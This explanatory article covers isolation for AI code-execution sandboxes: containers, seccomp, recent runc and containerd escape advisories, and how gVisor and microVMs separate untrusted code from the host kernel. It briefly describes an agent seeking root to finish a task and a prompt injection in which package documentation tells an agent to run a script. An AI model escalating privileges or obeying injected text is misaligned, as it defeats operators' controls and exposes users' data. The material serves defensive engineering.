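# Why AI code-execution sandboxes put gVisor or a microVM beneath containers

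## What a container isolates and what it shares with the host

An AI code-execution sandbox runs programs written by a language model and limits what they can reach. Chat assistants use sandboxes to do calculations and draw charts, while coding agents may work in one for hours, installing packages and running tests. The code is new each time and usually nobody has read it, so operators treat it as untrusted. Many products package the sandbox as a container, the usual way of shipping Linux software, and then put gVisor or a microVM beneath it. gVisor is an open-source program that itself handles the requests the code makes to the operating system. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own operating-system kernel.

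### From a request to a system call

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for a chart. The model writes a short Python program, but it can only produce text, so the program around the model, called the harness, has to run the code. The harness extracts the code from the reply, runs it, and returns the output, which here is an image or an error message. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a conference talk by an engineer who works on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, describes the same loop in reinforcement-learning training, where a grader scores the result and the score is used to adjust the model. The model makes many such attempts, called rollouts, in parallel.

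The simplest harness would start Python directly on the machine. On Linux, this means calling `fork()` to duplicate a running process and `exec()` to load a new program into the duplicate. Bhardwaj begins with this design and finds that it doesn't limit what the new process can request from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also doesn't stop the process from starting others until the machine has no capacity left for anyone else's work.

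The first problem depends on how the processor separates applications from the kernel. On the usual server chips, applications run in user mode ("ring 3") and the kernel runs in kernel mode ("ring 0"). Code in user mode can calculate and rearrange its own memory, but it cannot directly control the disk or network card, or read another process's memory. To request such an operation, it makes a system call by putting a number that identifies the request, along with some arguments, where the kernel expects them and executing a special instruction. The processor then switches to kernel mode and runs the kernel's code, which checks the request, does the work and returns control to the application. `print(3 + 3)` needs the kernel to print the result but not to do the addition. The chart program makes system calls to open the spreadsheet, get memory and save the picture.

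A program can gain power it should not have in two ways, which people often confuse. The first is to become root, the Linux administrator. Root is a user identity that passes most of the kernel's permission checks, so code running as root may be able to read SSH keys and other secrets. But that code still runs in user mode and has to make system calls like any other program. The second way is to exploit a flaw in the kernel so that the attacker's own instructions run in kernel mode, where they face no permission checks and can access the memory of every process on the machine. Neither requires malice on the model's part. Bhardwaj gives the example of an overzealous agent that tries to obtain root merely to finish its task.

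### Namespaces, control groups and seccomp

A Linux container is a combination of kernel features applied to a group of processes. The three most relevant here are namespaces, control groups and seccomp.

Namespaces control which system resources a container's processes can see. The Linux man page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux has eight types. A PID namespace gives the container its own process numbers, starting at 1. A mount namespace gives it its own arrangement of file systems, so a directory can exist inside the container but not on the host. A network namespace gives it separate network devices and ports. A user namespace gives it separate user and group IDs, so a process can be root inside the container and an ordinary user outside it. The other four cover the hostname,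 certain channels for messages between processes, the visible root of the control-group tree, and some clocks.

Namespaces isolate some kernel resources only partly and others not at all. The time namespace covers the boot clock and the monotonic clock, which count elapsed time, but not the date. The kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, has no namespace. Docker, the most familiar tool for running containers, cites this lack of isolation as its reason for blocking the system calls that set the date or use the keyring.

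Even with its own process numbers and file system, a process can still use up the host's memory. Control groups (cgroups) limit how much processes can consume. Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), the kernel's reference document, describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one group and a limit on a group also applies to everything below it. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a program cannot escape a limit by spawning children. Each resource has its own controller. The Linux man-pages' *CGROUPS(7)* lists controllers for processor time, memory, disk traffic and the number of processes, the last of which guards against a program that forks endlessly. No controller is on by default, so a resource is limited only if someone has set a limit.

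Seccomp filters system calls. A process installs a small filter program, and the kernel then runs it on each system call before carrying out the call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns an action: allow the call, log it, refuse it with an error, kill the process, or pass the decision to another program. Child processes inherit the filter.

Many system call arguments are only memory addresses (the name of a file to open, for instance, is passed as the address of some text), and the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that filters may not follow such addresses. This prevents a known trick in which a program changes the text between the check and the use. It also means that a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot allow one file and refuse another by name. The same document says that system call filtering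 "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people building one.

The better a filter's author knows the program, the more system calls the filter can block. Docker's default profile permits only the calls it lists, which by Docker's rough count blocks around 44 of more than 300. The blocked calls include those for loading kernel modules, rebooting the machine, and using io_uring, an interface for fast input and output whose flaws have made container escapes possible. Docker describes the profile as "moderately protective" and widely compatible, which seems about right.

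A much tighter profile is possible for a program that never changes. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon Web Services engineers about their microVM software, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls. It also cites a measurement by Tsai and colleagues in which a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04, now an old release, needed 224, plus 52 variants of `ioctl`, a single call that covers many unrelated device operations. An agent that may install anything is much closer to the second case. Bhardwaj points out that if the filter blocks a legitimate tool, the user has to wait until the operator revises the policy.

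### One kernel for every container

With all three features in place, the harness starts the chart program in a container. Python is process number 1 inside the container, but it runs as an ordinary process on the host, with a number such as 48213, because there is no second operating system for it to run on. An administrator who lists the host's processes sees it among the others.

When the program opens the spreadsheet, the processor switches to kernel mode and continues in the host kernel. That kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the file name among the container's own mounts, checks permissions, counts any memory it uses against the container's control group, and returns. System calls from another customer's container on the same machine enter the same running kernel. The namespaces, control groups and seccomp filter are also features of that kernel, so the code that enforces the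 separation is part of the program that the untrusted code is calling. The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers argues against using these features as a first line of defence, largely because an attack on the kernel still reaches the host, even though the features shrink the part of the kernel that an attacker can reach.

### The runtime, and how a team can replace it

"Container" has two meanings, and the phrase "beneath the container" makes little sense until the reader distinguishes them. Agache and colleagues note in a footnote that the word refers both to a way of packaging code and to the usual Linux implementation of that packaging, and that the packaging can exist without the implementation. Everything so far has been about the implementation, but developers mostly care about the packaging.

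The two meet at a fairly narrow point in a stack of four layers:

- The image is a packed file system that holds the program and the libraries it needs.
- The container manager fetches images, prepares storage and networking, and keeps track of what is running. In Docker's case this is Docker Engine together with a component named containerd.
- The container runtime takes one prepared container and starts it. The default is runc, which sets up the namespaces, control groups and seccomp filter and then launches the program.
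- The kernel carries out the program's system calls. Once the program is running under runc, those calls go directly to the host kernel, and runc has no part in them.

The manager passes the runtime a directory and a configuration file that follow a published standard, the Open Container Initiative (OCI) runtime specification. gVisor's *OCI Quick Start* does this by hand, unpacking Docker's `hello-world` image into a directory, adding a `config.json` file that specifies which program to start, and giving both to a runtime. The image doesn't depend on a particular runtime, so any program that accepts the directory and configuration file and can run the software inside can replace runc. iximiuz Labs, a site that teaches container technology, lists runc as the reference implementation, along with crun, a faster one written in C, and runsc, which is gVisor's runtime.

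In practice the replacement can be one option on a command. With gVisor installed and registered, gVisor's *Docker Quick Start* runs the same image as before with

`docker run --runtime=runsc --rm hello-world`

and leaving out the `--runtime` option gives the machine's default runtime, normally runc. Docker's *Alternative container runtimes* shows the equivalent for Kata Containers, a project that runs containers inside virtual machines: the option becomes `--runtime io.containerd.kata.v2` and the rest of the command stays as it was. Both projects supply a shim, a small adapter through which containerd controls a runtime. On Kubernetes, the system that many companies use to run containers across a fleet of machines, the choice is a field in the description of each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together). Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* suggests using the field to put only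 the workloads that need strong protection on a runtime with hardware virtualization, since the extra isolation costs some overhead.

A team can keep its images, its build process and most of its commands while changing what separates the program from the host kernel. gVisor runs unmodified Linux programs, but according to its project FAQ, some containers that work under runc fail under runsc, usually because gVisor lacks a feature or behaves differently.

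Firecracker fits into the stack less directly because it is a virtual machine monitor, the host program that sets up a virtual machine, and not a container runtime. Agache and colleagues say it replaces QEMU, an older and far larger monitor, "rather than Docker or Kubernetes". Other software has to connect it to the container tools. Kata does this kind of work. According to Red Hat, which builds a product on it, Kata's runtime creates a virtual machine for each Kubernetes pod and places the pod's containers inside. A harness can also skip the container tools and boot a virtual machine directly from a kernel and a disk image, as in the design Bhardwaj describes.

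### Three arrangements side by side

The simple system call `getpid`, which returns the calling process's ID, shows the difference. In a plain container, the host kernel looks up the process in its tables and returns the process's ID in the container's namespace.

On gVisor the call goes to the Sentry, the part of gVisor that acts as a kernel. The Sentry keeps its own table of processes, which do not exist as processes on the host, and returns the number from that table without making a system call to the host. In gVisor's default mode, the host kernel's seccomp code catches the call and diverts it to the Sentry, but the host kernel does not carry it out. Other requests do need the host, and for those the Sentry makes a limited set of system calls of its own. The `dmesg` command, which prints the kernel's log, shows the substitution. In gVisor's example, an ordinary process is refused, while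 a process in the sandbox gets "Starting gVisor..." and a series of joke messages, all of which the Sentry generates on request.

In a microVM, the call is handled by the guest kernel, an ordinary Linux kernel. It runs in kernel mode, but the processor confines it to the virtual machine, and it can handle a call like `getpid` without involving the host. When the program reads a file that is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the data from a virtual disk, and software on the host handles that request.

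Under gVisor, an operator can grant a container every administrative privilege without giving the program or the sandbox any privilege on the host, according to the project's guide to running Docker in gVisor. In a microVM, an attacker who fully takes over the guest kernel controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the monitor or in KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines.

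| Arrangement | Kernel that first handles the program's system calls | Where that kernel runs | What an attacker controls after taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container (runc) | Host kernel | Kernel mode on the host | The host and every container on it |
| Container on gVisor (runsc) | Sentry | User mode on the host, as a restricted process | That restricted process |
| Container in a microVM | Guest kernel | Kernel mode inside the virtual machine | That virtual machine |

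## Deciding whether a container alone is enough

A shared kernel is dangerous only if a program on the machine might attack it. A company that runs its own reviewed software in plain containers has little reason to expect an attack from inside. How much an AI sandbox needs gVisor or a microVM beneath it depends on where the code comes from and whose data is on the same machine, and both vary a lot between products.

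### Where hostile code could come from

Agents run code faster than anyone could review it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on confining agents' code on developers' own computers, describes agents that install packages, run tests and execute generated Python dozens of times a minute. Much of this code comes from third parties. A single install command can run scripts by people the user has never heard of, and build steps and plugins bring in more.

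On a public service, the user may be the attacker. Anyone with an account can ask the model to write a program that probes the machine, or upload one and ask the model to run it.

An honest user can also end up running an attacker's code through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a language model in text that the model will read. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, describes the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive in content that the agent retrieves and not in the user's request. The attacker does not need an account with the product and only has to put text where an agent will find it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the documentation of a package that the test uses, and one line there tells AI assistants to run a certain setup script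 first. The model gets the developer's request and the documentation in the same stream of text and does not reliably tell instructions from data, so it may write the command, and the harness will run it.

Podala Narasimha argues that designers should assume a successful injection gives the attacker full control of what the agent does next. He reports no measured success rates, so his paper doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a sensible assumption for choosing a boundary, because training and input filters make bad behaviour less likely but cannot rule it out.

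Finally, an agent can do harm without an attacker. Podala Narasimha lists model error and feedback loops among the causes, and the agent in Bhardwaj's example, which tries to become root to finish its task, is another case. Containers handle most such accidents well, because a command that deletes the wrong directory or uses up all the memory does its damage inside the container. An agent that runs into a restriction and looks for a flaw to get past it is harder to contain. Bhardwaj counts models' growing skill at finding and combining bugs as a reason to add further separation. A 2026 study, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, sets out to measure how well leading models can break out of containers.

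### The seccomp dilemma

Tightening a container's seccomp filter works badly for agents, because an agent's next tool may be a compiler, a database or a web browser. A filter that allows only the 15 system calls that Agache and colleagues give for a trivial program leaves hostile code very little of the kernel to attack, but the operator will be under pressure to loosen it each time it breaks a tool. A filter that permits everything in a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation must allow 224 system calls and 52 kinds of `ioctl` request, which hostile code can also use.

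Agache and colleagues regard seccomp as the most important security boundary in a Linux container, so a loose filter is a serious weakness. They also note that the Ubuntu installation needs `/proc` and `/sys`, two directories of pseudo-files that programs use to read information about the system and change its settings. A program reads these files with the same system calls it uses for any other file, so a seccomp filter cannot single them out. Agache and colleagues cite two publicly catalogued kernel flaws, CVE-2018-17972 and CVE-2017-18344, as examples of information leaking this way.

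Agache and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. If most bugs are in code that ordinary programs rarely run, blocking rarely used system calls reduces risk by more than the number of blocked calls suggests. Docker's default filter takes roughly this approach. But hostile code, unlike an ordinary program, can go straight to the most obscure call the filter still permits.

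### What has failed, according to the advisories

Container escapes can come from flaws in the kernel or in the container runtime. A kernel flaw is in the code that handles system calls, so a running program can try to exploit it at any moment. To fix it, the operator has to update the host's kernel. A runtime flaw is in the software that prepares and starts containers, which runs in user mode, usually with root privileges on the host, and often handles files that an attacker may have supplied. The operator can fix it by updating that software.

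The recent advisories for runc, containerd and NVIDIA's toolkit all concern flaws in the container runtime or the tools around it. They are good evidence of how secure that software is, but they provide little evidence about the kernel's security.

In January 2024 the developers of runc disclosed a flaw that allowed a full escape to the host. According to Sarai's notice to other developers (*runc*, 2024), runc left one of its own file handles open while starting the container's program, which gave the program a way back to the host's file system. Sarai offers no general workaround except to run only trusted images and never use `runc exec`, the command that starts another process in a running container. Avoiding `runc exec` is awkward for agents, because a harness that sends successive commands to one open container usually depends on it.

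Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025. Some files in `/proc` control the whole host, and runc is supposed to stop containers from writing to them. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that each flaw bypassed this protection differently and that all three allowed a full escape. One was in how runc hides sensitive files, another was in how it sets up the container's console, and the third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes. Two of the three affected every known version of runc. The developers already knew that redirected writes were possible and had discussed them at conferences as future work, but the reports arrived before the full fix was ready. The runtimes crun and youki had similar flaws, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

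In *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS) told customers that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate one customer from another. AWS still had to update runc across a long list of services, but because it relied on a different boundary, it could state that these runc flaws posed no risk between customers.

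The runc flaw of June 2026 was minor. A malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a fixed set of links on the host (Sarai, 2026, *CVE-2026-41579*). Docker prepared images in a way that prevented this, but Podman (a similar tool) and containerd did not.

In the same month, AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) reported five flaws in the component through which Kubernetes controls containerd. The most severe let an attacker tamper with images stored on a shared machine and so run code in other pods. Another let a crafted image run commands on the host. The remaining three could expose host files, give a container access to devices and directories it should not have, or crash containerd and disrupt every container on the machine. A team that replaces runc with runsc normally still runs containerd, so it still has to patch flaws like these.

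Sandboxes that need a graphics processor often also depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the host's graphics processors available inside containers. NVD's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw through which a crafted image could gain access to the host's file system. The toolkit checked something before using it, and an attacker could change it in between. Seccomp avoids this kind of error by not following memory addresses. The UAE Cyber Security Council later relayed an NVIDIA notice covering versions up to 1.17.3, with a fix in 1.17.4. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists two further flaws, one of which could give an attacker higher privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another check-then-use flaw in the toolkit, from 2026, that could allow an attacker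 to run code and gain privileges.

| Disclosed | Component | What an attacker could reach | Version with the fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | runc | The host (full escape) | 1.1.12 | Sarai |
| 2024 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | The host's file system | Later than 1.16.1 | NVD |
| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Higher privileges, data | 1.17.8 | Tenable |
| November 2025 | runc | The host (full escape) | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
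| June 2026 | runc | A few files and links on the host | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 | Sarai |
| June 2026 | containerd | The host, other pods | Patched releases of the affected series (1.7 to 2.3) | AWS |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Code execution, higher privileges | 1.19.1 | Red Hat |

This is a poor record for a security boundary, but not every product is equally exposed. Most of these attacks require control over the image or how the container starts. The clearest exception is the January 2024 flaw, which could affect a harness that only ran new commands in an existing container. A chat assistant that runs every program in one operator-built image that users can't change gives an attacker few ways to carry out these attacks. A coding agent that builds and starts images on the host's own runtime is far more exposed. Sarai notes that a Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image)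 was enough to exploit the November 2025 flaws.

The advisories also suggest that user namespaces are the most worthwhile hardening measure. When they map root inside the container to a non-root user on the host, a container process cannot write to the `/proc` files involved in two of the November 2025 flaws. For the redirected writes, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs with reduced privileges. AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security modules that add access rules, could not stop the full form of that attack. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from them as security flaws.

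### How exposure grows with the number of runs

Nobody can say in advance what share of runs will be hostile, but an assumed figure shows how much the volume matters. Assume that 1 run in 10,000 is hostile and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs is hostile is then

$1 - (1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$

At this rate, the chance of at least one hostile run is about 7% over 700 runs and about 99.9% over 70,000 runs, where the operator should expect around seven. A small internal tool might take months to reach 700 runs, while a popular product or a large training job could pass 70,000 in a day.

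This calculation measures exposure, the chance that the machines run any hostile code, not the chance of an escape. To escape, a hostile program also needs a reachable flaw that the operator hasn't patched. If 1 hostile run in 100 escaped, the chance of at least one escape in 70,000 runs would be about 7%.

The 1 in 100 is also an assumption, and in practice the rate would not stay constant. It may be close to zero on a fully patched machine and then jump when someone publishes a flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the publication of that year's toolkit flaw to July 1 and the fixed package for Amazon Linux 2023 to July 20. A service with 700 runs a day would make 13,300 runs in those 19 days, and at the rate of hostile runs assumed earlier, the chance of at least one being hostile is about 74%. Many of those runs could not have exploited this flaw, since a sandbox without the toolkit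 isn't affected.

Hostile runs are also likely to come in clusters, because one poisoned package can reach hundreds of agents on the same afternoon. For the same average rate, clustering makes a month with no hostile runs more likely, but it also means an operator may face many attacks at once.

The damage from a successful escape depends partly on how many tenants share the machine. Agache and colleagues calculate that a server with 1 TB of memory could hold up to 8,000 of the smallest functions on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' short programs. If those functions belonged to different customers and shared one kernel, a single kernel exploit could expose all of them. On a machine with one tenant, the damage depends on what that tenant keeps there. Training runs may all belong to one company, but Bhardwaj lists model weights among the things a research sandbox has to protect,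 and weights can be worth more than any customer's files.

### When a stronger boundary adds little

An agent running on a developer's own laptop doesn't put other customers at risk. However, an ordinary process running under the developer's account can usually read the valuable data there, including SSH keys, source code and the rest of the home directory, without exploiting anything. The urgent task is to restrict which files and network addresses the agent's code can use. A separate kernel does that only if someone also decides which of them to share with it.

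Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs fit this situation poorly. Containers need images and some configuration, and microVMs need access to KVM. Both take time to start, which a user notices when an agent runs dozens of short commands. Developers also often can't freely use administrator rights on their work machines. Their alternative, Sandlock, is a process-level sandbox that restricts an ordinary process on the host and needs no image, root access or control groups.

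Sandlock enforces a rule differently depending on whether it can be fixed before the program starts. It hands fixed rules, such as which directories the program may read, to the kernel through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process give up access to files and network ports. A seccomp filter handles system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Other decisions depend on what the program does while running, such as which server it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the server's address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so the program cannot swap in another address after the check. Sandlock can also hold back a program's changes to files until someone accepts or discards them.

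The design also limits the damage from prompt injection. Following earlier work on separating an agent's abilities, Wang and Zheng split a task into stages with different permissions. A stage that reads private data might have no network access, while the stage with network access sees only what the first passes to it. A hijacked stage can use only its own permissions, but it can still pass misleading text to the next stage. The protection also depends on the developer dividing the task sensibly.

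In the paper's own preliminary tests on one machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and the same command took about 44 times as long in Docker. All ten checks on files, network access and resource limits gave the intended result. These checks show that the rules work as written, but not how they would hold up against a skilled attacker.

Sandlock also leaves the host kernel exposed, because every call that its rules permit still runs there. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from its threat model. For hostile code from many tenants, they write, "a microVM remains the right answer." Their argument is therefore about developers' machines and supports a stronger boundary on shared servers.

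Another option is to give each customer an ordinary virtual machine and run that customer's containers inside it. The containers then share a kernel only with other work for the same customer. AWS Lambda began this way, but its engineers later replaced the design. Agache and colleagues attribute the change to the seccomp dilemma and the difficulty of fitting changing workloads into fixed-size virtual machines. They do not mention an attack that crossed from one customer to another. Lambda has an enormous number of small, short-lived functions, but a company with twenty customers and steady workloads may hardly notice the packing problem. The company would still depend on the virtual machine software, which has flaws too, and would still have to decide whether one customer's users need protection from each other.

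### Conditions for relying on a hardened container

Podala Narasimha's own example of a sandbox shows what hardening involves. The program does not run as root and has none of root's separate powers, which Linux calls capabilities. Its main file system is read-only, its memory and processor time have limits, and it receives no Kubernetes credentials. A cryptographic fingerprint fixes exactly which image it uses. He adds gVisor beneath all this, because a single kernel flaw would otherwise be enough for an escape. Leaving out that layer is reasonable if all of the following are true:

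- Only one tenant's code and data are on the machine or virtual machine, and its users do not need protection from each other.
- The host holds no credentials, model weights or other data whose loss would be serious, and the operator can wipe and rebuild it after an incident.
- The operator chooses the images, and neither users nor agents can supply an image, a Dockerfile or mount settings to the host's runtime.
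- The container uses a user namespace in which its root is not the host's root, along with the other restrictions above and at least Docker's default seccomp filter.
- Someone is responsible for installing fixes for the kernel, runc, containerd and any GPU toolkit within days, and can stop new runs if a serious flaw has no fix yet.

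## How gVisor answers system calls in place of the host kernel

An operator who cannot meet all of those conditions can keep the container and change what handles its system calls. gVisor has three parts: the runsc runtime; the Sentry, which acts as the kernel; and the Gofer, which opens the container's files on the host. According to gVisor's overview, each sandbox has its own Sentry, and each container in it has its own Gofer. The Sentry and the Gofer both run as ordinary processes on the host kernel.

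### Reading a file

The chart program opens and reads the uploaded spreadsheet with two system calls, `open` and `read`. In the steps below, gVisor catches calls in its default way, and directfs, an option that changes which process opens files, is off.

1. Python makes the `open` call and the processor switches to the host kernel. The kernel's seccomp code stops the call and diverts it to the Sentry. The host kernel has received a call number and some arguments, but it does not look up the file.
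2. The Sentry finds the name among the container's mounts and checks permissions, using tables in its own memory. The host kernel receives nothing about the file.
3. The spreadsheet is on the host's disk and the Sentry may not open host files, so it sends a request to the Gofer. To the host kernel this is one process passing data to another.
4. The Gofer opens the file. The host kernel receives an ordinary `open` call from the Gofer and carries it out.
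5. The Gofer passes the Sentry a file descriptor, the handle through which a Linux process uses an open file. The Sentry keeps it and gives Python a different descriptor, which has a meaning only inside the sandbox.
6. Python calls `read`. The host kernel again stops the call and diverts it. The Sentry then makes a `read` call of its own on the Gofer's descriptor and copies the data into Python's memory.

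By the end, the host kernel has carried out an `open` for the Gofer and a `read` for the Sentry, but no system calls for Python. Python's request triggered the read, but the Sentry set the arguments that the host kernel received. An operator can also deny the Sentry all file system access, in which case the Gofer does the reading too.

The Sentry handles some files without the Gofer. It generates the contents of `/proc`, so a program that changes a kernel setting there changes the Sentry's setting, not the host's. Two of the runc flaws of November 2025 depended on a container being able to reach the host's `/proc` files.

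### Sending data over the network

Suppose the program now uploads its chart to a web server. It creates a socket (the endpoint of a connection), connects it to the server and sends the image. The Sentry is not allowed to create host sockets or call `connect` on the host, but it can handle the program's calls itself because it contains a complete network stack, the code that turns a stream of data into packets and back.

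When the program creates the socket, the Sentry adds an entry to its own tables and does not request a socket from the host kernel. When the program connects, the Sentry chooses a port number and a starting sequence number, builds the opening packet, and writes it to a virtual Ethernet device. The host kernel receives the finished packet and routes it out through the real network card. The Sentry sends the image the same way, in packets that already have their addresses and checksums. Replies arrive at the virtual device, where the Sentry reads them and reassembles the data for the program.

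The host's networking code still forwards every packet, but the sandboxed program can't reach a lot of that code because it has no host socket on which to set options. gVisor (2020) reports that Linux's most common socket types have over 150 options, and that Linux's networking code is about 1.1 million lines long, several times the size of all of gVisor.

Creating the virtual device requires root, so an administrator normally starts runsc with `sudo`. After setup, runsc restarts itself without root privileges before any untrusted code runs.

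None of this limits where the program can send data. If a prompt injection causes an agent to upload a customer's files, the Sentry will build the packets as usual. The operator has to restrict destinations separately, through network rules for the container.

### Systrap and KVM

gVisor calls its mechanism for catching system calls a platform, and it currently supports two. Both also catch page faults, which happen when a program touches memory that has nothing behind it yet, because the Sentry manages the program's memory as well.

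Systrap, the default, uses a seccomp filter to stop every system call the program makes, whereas seccomp filters usually permit some calls and refuse others. The Sentry reads the call's number and arguments, handles the call, puts the result where the program will read it, and resumes the program. Systrap needs no virtualization hardware, so it suits rented cloud machines, which are usually virtual machines themselves.

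gVisor's KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization hardware, which gives a guest its own user mode and kernel mode. A commenter on LWN's *Updates in container isolation* (2018) explains that the program runs in the guest's ring 3, while gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, runs in the guest's ring 0 and in ring 3 on the host. The program's system calls therefore go to the Sentry without first passing through the host kernel. The platform uses the same hardware as a virtual machine, but it has no Linux guest kernel and gVisor emulates no devices. Under nested virtualization, KVM is generally slower than systrap.

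An administrator can switch between the Systrap and KVM platforms without changing the container, but the two expose different parts of the host kernel. Systrap depends on seccomp, and the KVM platform depends on the kernel's virtualization code. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes a flaw in that code from 2026, Januscape, that let an attacker in a virtual machine take over the host. Nested virtualization uses the faulty code, which most standard deployments otherwise skip. The demonstrated attack was an escape from a virtual machine, and it does not show that a program under gVisor, which has no control over the guest's kernel mode, could do the same.

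### The trouble with checking a call and letting it through

In a simpler design, a supervisor inspects each system call before the host kernel handles it. Some sandboxes do this with ptrace, a Linux facility that debuggers use to stop and examine a program. gVisor's *Security Model* objects that an approved call still runs in the host kernel (as it does with Sandlock, the process-level sandbox for developers' machines), and that the check is unreliable if the program has several threads.

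Suppose the supervisor's rule permits `/data/sales.csv` and forbids `/data/payroll.csv`. The program calls `open`, which takes the memory address of the file name.

1. The supervisor reads the name at that address, finds `/data/sales.csv` and approves the call.
2. Another thread of the program writes `/data/payroll.csv` at the same address.
3. The host kernel reads the name and opens the payroll file.

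The supervisor correctly applied the right rule, but the name changed before the kernel read it, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The Sentry can avoid this much as Sandlock does, by copying the file name once and using the copy for both the permission check and the lookup. The host kernel never goes back to the program's version, because the original call never resumes.

gVisor can still make this kind of mistake elsewhere, for example where the Sentry and the Gofer keep separate records of the same file. A serious flaw of 2018 was in exactly that place.

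### What the Sentry may do on the host

gVisor's design has two main principles. The Sentry never passes a program's system call straight to the host, so every call it supports needs its own implementation in the Sentry. The Sentry's own host calls are also restricted to a short list, which matters most if an attacker takes over the Sentry.

According to a 2019 gVisor blog post, the Linux kernel had about 350 system calls, of which the Sentry implemented 237. To do this, the Sentry needed 53 host calls without networking and 68 with it. If it attempted any other call, the host kernel would block it and kill the sandbox. These numbers are old and only a rough guide to exposure, since one permitted call can lead to a great deal of kernel code. The current *Security Model* gives no total, but the permitted calls include those for duplicating and closing file descriptors, setting timers, managing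 signals and coordinating threads.

This avoids the seccomp dilemma because gVisor's filter applies to the Sentry, a single program whose developers know which host calls it needs. An agent can add a compiler or a database without anyone loosening that filter, but the new tool will fail if it needs a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

The Sentry also runs as an unprivileged user with its own namespaces, including a mount namespace with no files in it. The same kernel features confine a plain container, but in gVisor the untrusted program must take over the Sentry before it can try to escape them.

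Several rules for gVisor's developers aim to make such a takeover less likely:

- They write the Sentry in Go, a language that checks array bounds and manages memory automatically. Linux is mostly in C, where a small slip can let an attacker overwrite memory.
- Go lets a programmer bypass its checks through a package named `unsafe`. gVisor's developers may use it only in files whose names end in `unsafe.go`, so that reviewers know where to look.
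- The Sentry may not include C code, and its core may not generally use outside libraries.
- Automated tests feed the Sentry unexpected input continuously, a practice called fuzzing, and the project investigates crashes in production.

Directfs is one of two options that relax the restrictions on the Sentry. When it is on, the Sentry itself opens files on the host instead of going through the Gofer, so an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can also make those system calls to the host kernel. Whether directfs is on depends on the gVisor release and its settings.

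An administrator can turn on host networking with `--network=host`, mainly for speed. The sandbox then uses the host's network stack instead of gVisor's, so a flaw in Linux's socket code can be enough for an attacker to reach the host. gVisor's developers would not count that as a flaw in gVisor.

### Does an escape really need two flaws?

The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers says that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. A hostile program could first exploit a flaw in how the Sentry handles a system call to run its own instructions inside the Sentry process. It would then control everything in that sandbox, but if the design works as intended, it would still be a restricted process on the host. To get further, it would need a flaw in the host kernel that it can reach through the host system calls the Sentry is allowed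 to make.

An attacker who takes over the Sentry can do serious harm even without exploiting a host kernel flaw. On Kubernetes, one Sentry serves a whole pod, and gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) acknowledges that a flaw in gVisor could let one container break into the others in its pod. Tenants who need protection from each other therefore need separate pods.

The same post uses a Linux kernel flaw from 2020 to show the benefit of a separate implementation. The flaw involved memory that the kernel shares with a program. According to the post, Go's bounds checks would probably have stopped the same mistake in the Sentry. Brewer (2020), in the Google Cloud blog post *gVisor*, says the flaw did not affect users of Google products that include gVisor. Both accounts come from the people who build and sell gVisor, but the reasoning is sound for flaws in code that the program can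 no longer call.

The claim is weaker for host code that the program can still influence. For example, when two programs in the sandbox communicate through a pipe, the Sentry may call `futex` on the host to make one wait for the other. The programs can't choose the arguments of that call, but they affect when and how often it happens. Exploiting a kernel flaw that needs carefully chosen arguments would still require control of the Sentry, but exploiting one that depends only on timing or on the contents of the data might not.

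The host kernel, for example, has to process packets even if the program never gets a host socket. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that a researcher used a 2026 flaw in the host's IPv4 code to get from a Firecracker microVM to root on the host. The flaw was in the code that handles packets arriving from guests, not in Firecracker or KVM. Nobody has shown that the attack works against gVisor, where the Sentry, rather than the program, builds most packets. But an attacker who had taken over the Sentry could write whatever packets its virtual device accepts, and a list of permitted system calls would not restrict their contents.

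Some attacks need no system call. The *Security Model* cites the POPSS flaw, which an attacker could exploit just by running code on the processor. The flaw also affected Xen, a widely used system for running virtual machines. gVisor relies on the host for protection against such attacks and against hardware side channels, which leak data through shared parts of the processor.

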